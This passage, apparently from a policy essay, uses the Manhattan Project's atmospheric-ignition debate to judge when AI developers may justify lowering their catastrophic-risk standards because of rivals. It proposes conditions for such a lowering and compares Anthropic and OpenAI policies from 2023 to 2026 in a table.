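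The scientists seem to have kept a strict standard for one risk despite their fear of Germany. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues calculated that this was practically impossible. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, although other participants' accounts cast doubt on that figure. Compton reportedly thought it better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. This fits the version of the argument that counts only extinction. In that version, a danger that would leave most people alive hardly raises the acceptable risk of killing everyone.

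The wartime atomic bomb project shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can last for years when both sides work in secret, and that discovering the mistake may change very little. One case cannot show how often organisations continue a project after their reasons for it have gone. The comparison is also imperfect because a superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, might cure diseases.

### When a lower standard would be justified

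A company that wants to accept more risk because of outside danger should first show that its AI would reduce that danger by a larger share than the launch risk people already accept. Anthropic's 2023 exception applied only if AI would help stop the reckless developer. The 2025 exceptions had no such requirement, so the companies could cite the danger a rival posed to justify the risk from their own AI.

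The company should also compare the total risk with a fixed baseline that excludes every developer's advanced AI, and set a ceiling for that total. Otherwise each company can add a small risk to what the one before it added, or two companies can each report that they add none. If rivals have already pushed the total above the ceiling, the company has a reason to ask governments to act, but that does not make a further increase safe.

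People who don't profit from the launch should see the unredacted evidence and estimate both the outside danger and the launch risk. They should make the two estimates separately, because a developer that wants to launch may get both wrong in ways that favor launching. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Such a body could also decide when a lower standard is warranted. It would be more independent than a company's own board, though a government that wants to win a race would also have a stake in the decision.

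Before a company treats the danger from a rival as fixed, it should offer to slow down if the rival does too, and publish the result. Otherwise two careful developers may race only because they mistrust each other. The Allies could not have made such an offer to Germany during the war, but AI companies can talk to one another and let in each other's evaluators.

A company should announce a lower standard before applying it, and explain the reasons where people will find them. Anthropic first stated that it had met its research threshold in a long document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

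Finally, the lower standard should expire on a set date unless independent reviewers find that the danger is still there. Otherwise people may keep hurrying after their original reason has gone, as happened in 1944. Returning to the old standard could mean withdrawing a model or stopping a training run, so the company would also have to be able to afford that. Anthropic's 2023 promise to plan its finances for a pause would have helped, but version 3.4 contains no such promise.

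The table compares these conditions with the four rules.

| Condition | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI must help reduce the danger | yes | no | no | no, but Anthropic must describe the benefits |
| The baseline excludes rivals' AI | yes, for setting safety levels | not specified | no | no |
| Outsiders check the estimates | consultation with governments | no | no | external review in some cases |
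| The company first offers a joint slowdown | no | no | no | no, but it must report its talks with other developers |
| The company explains itself publicly | as far as possible | acknowledges the adjustment | acknowledges the overall risk | yes, with redactions |
| The lower standard expires | no | no | no | no, but new risk reports are due every three to six months |

Anthropic's original exception comes closest to meeting the conditions for a justified lowering, and it had the narrowest trigger of the four. The 2026 rules require the most explanation, but they let a company continue where the original policy would have required it to pause.
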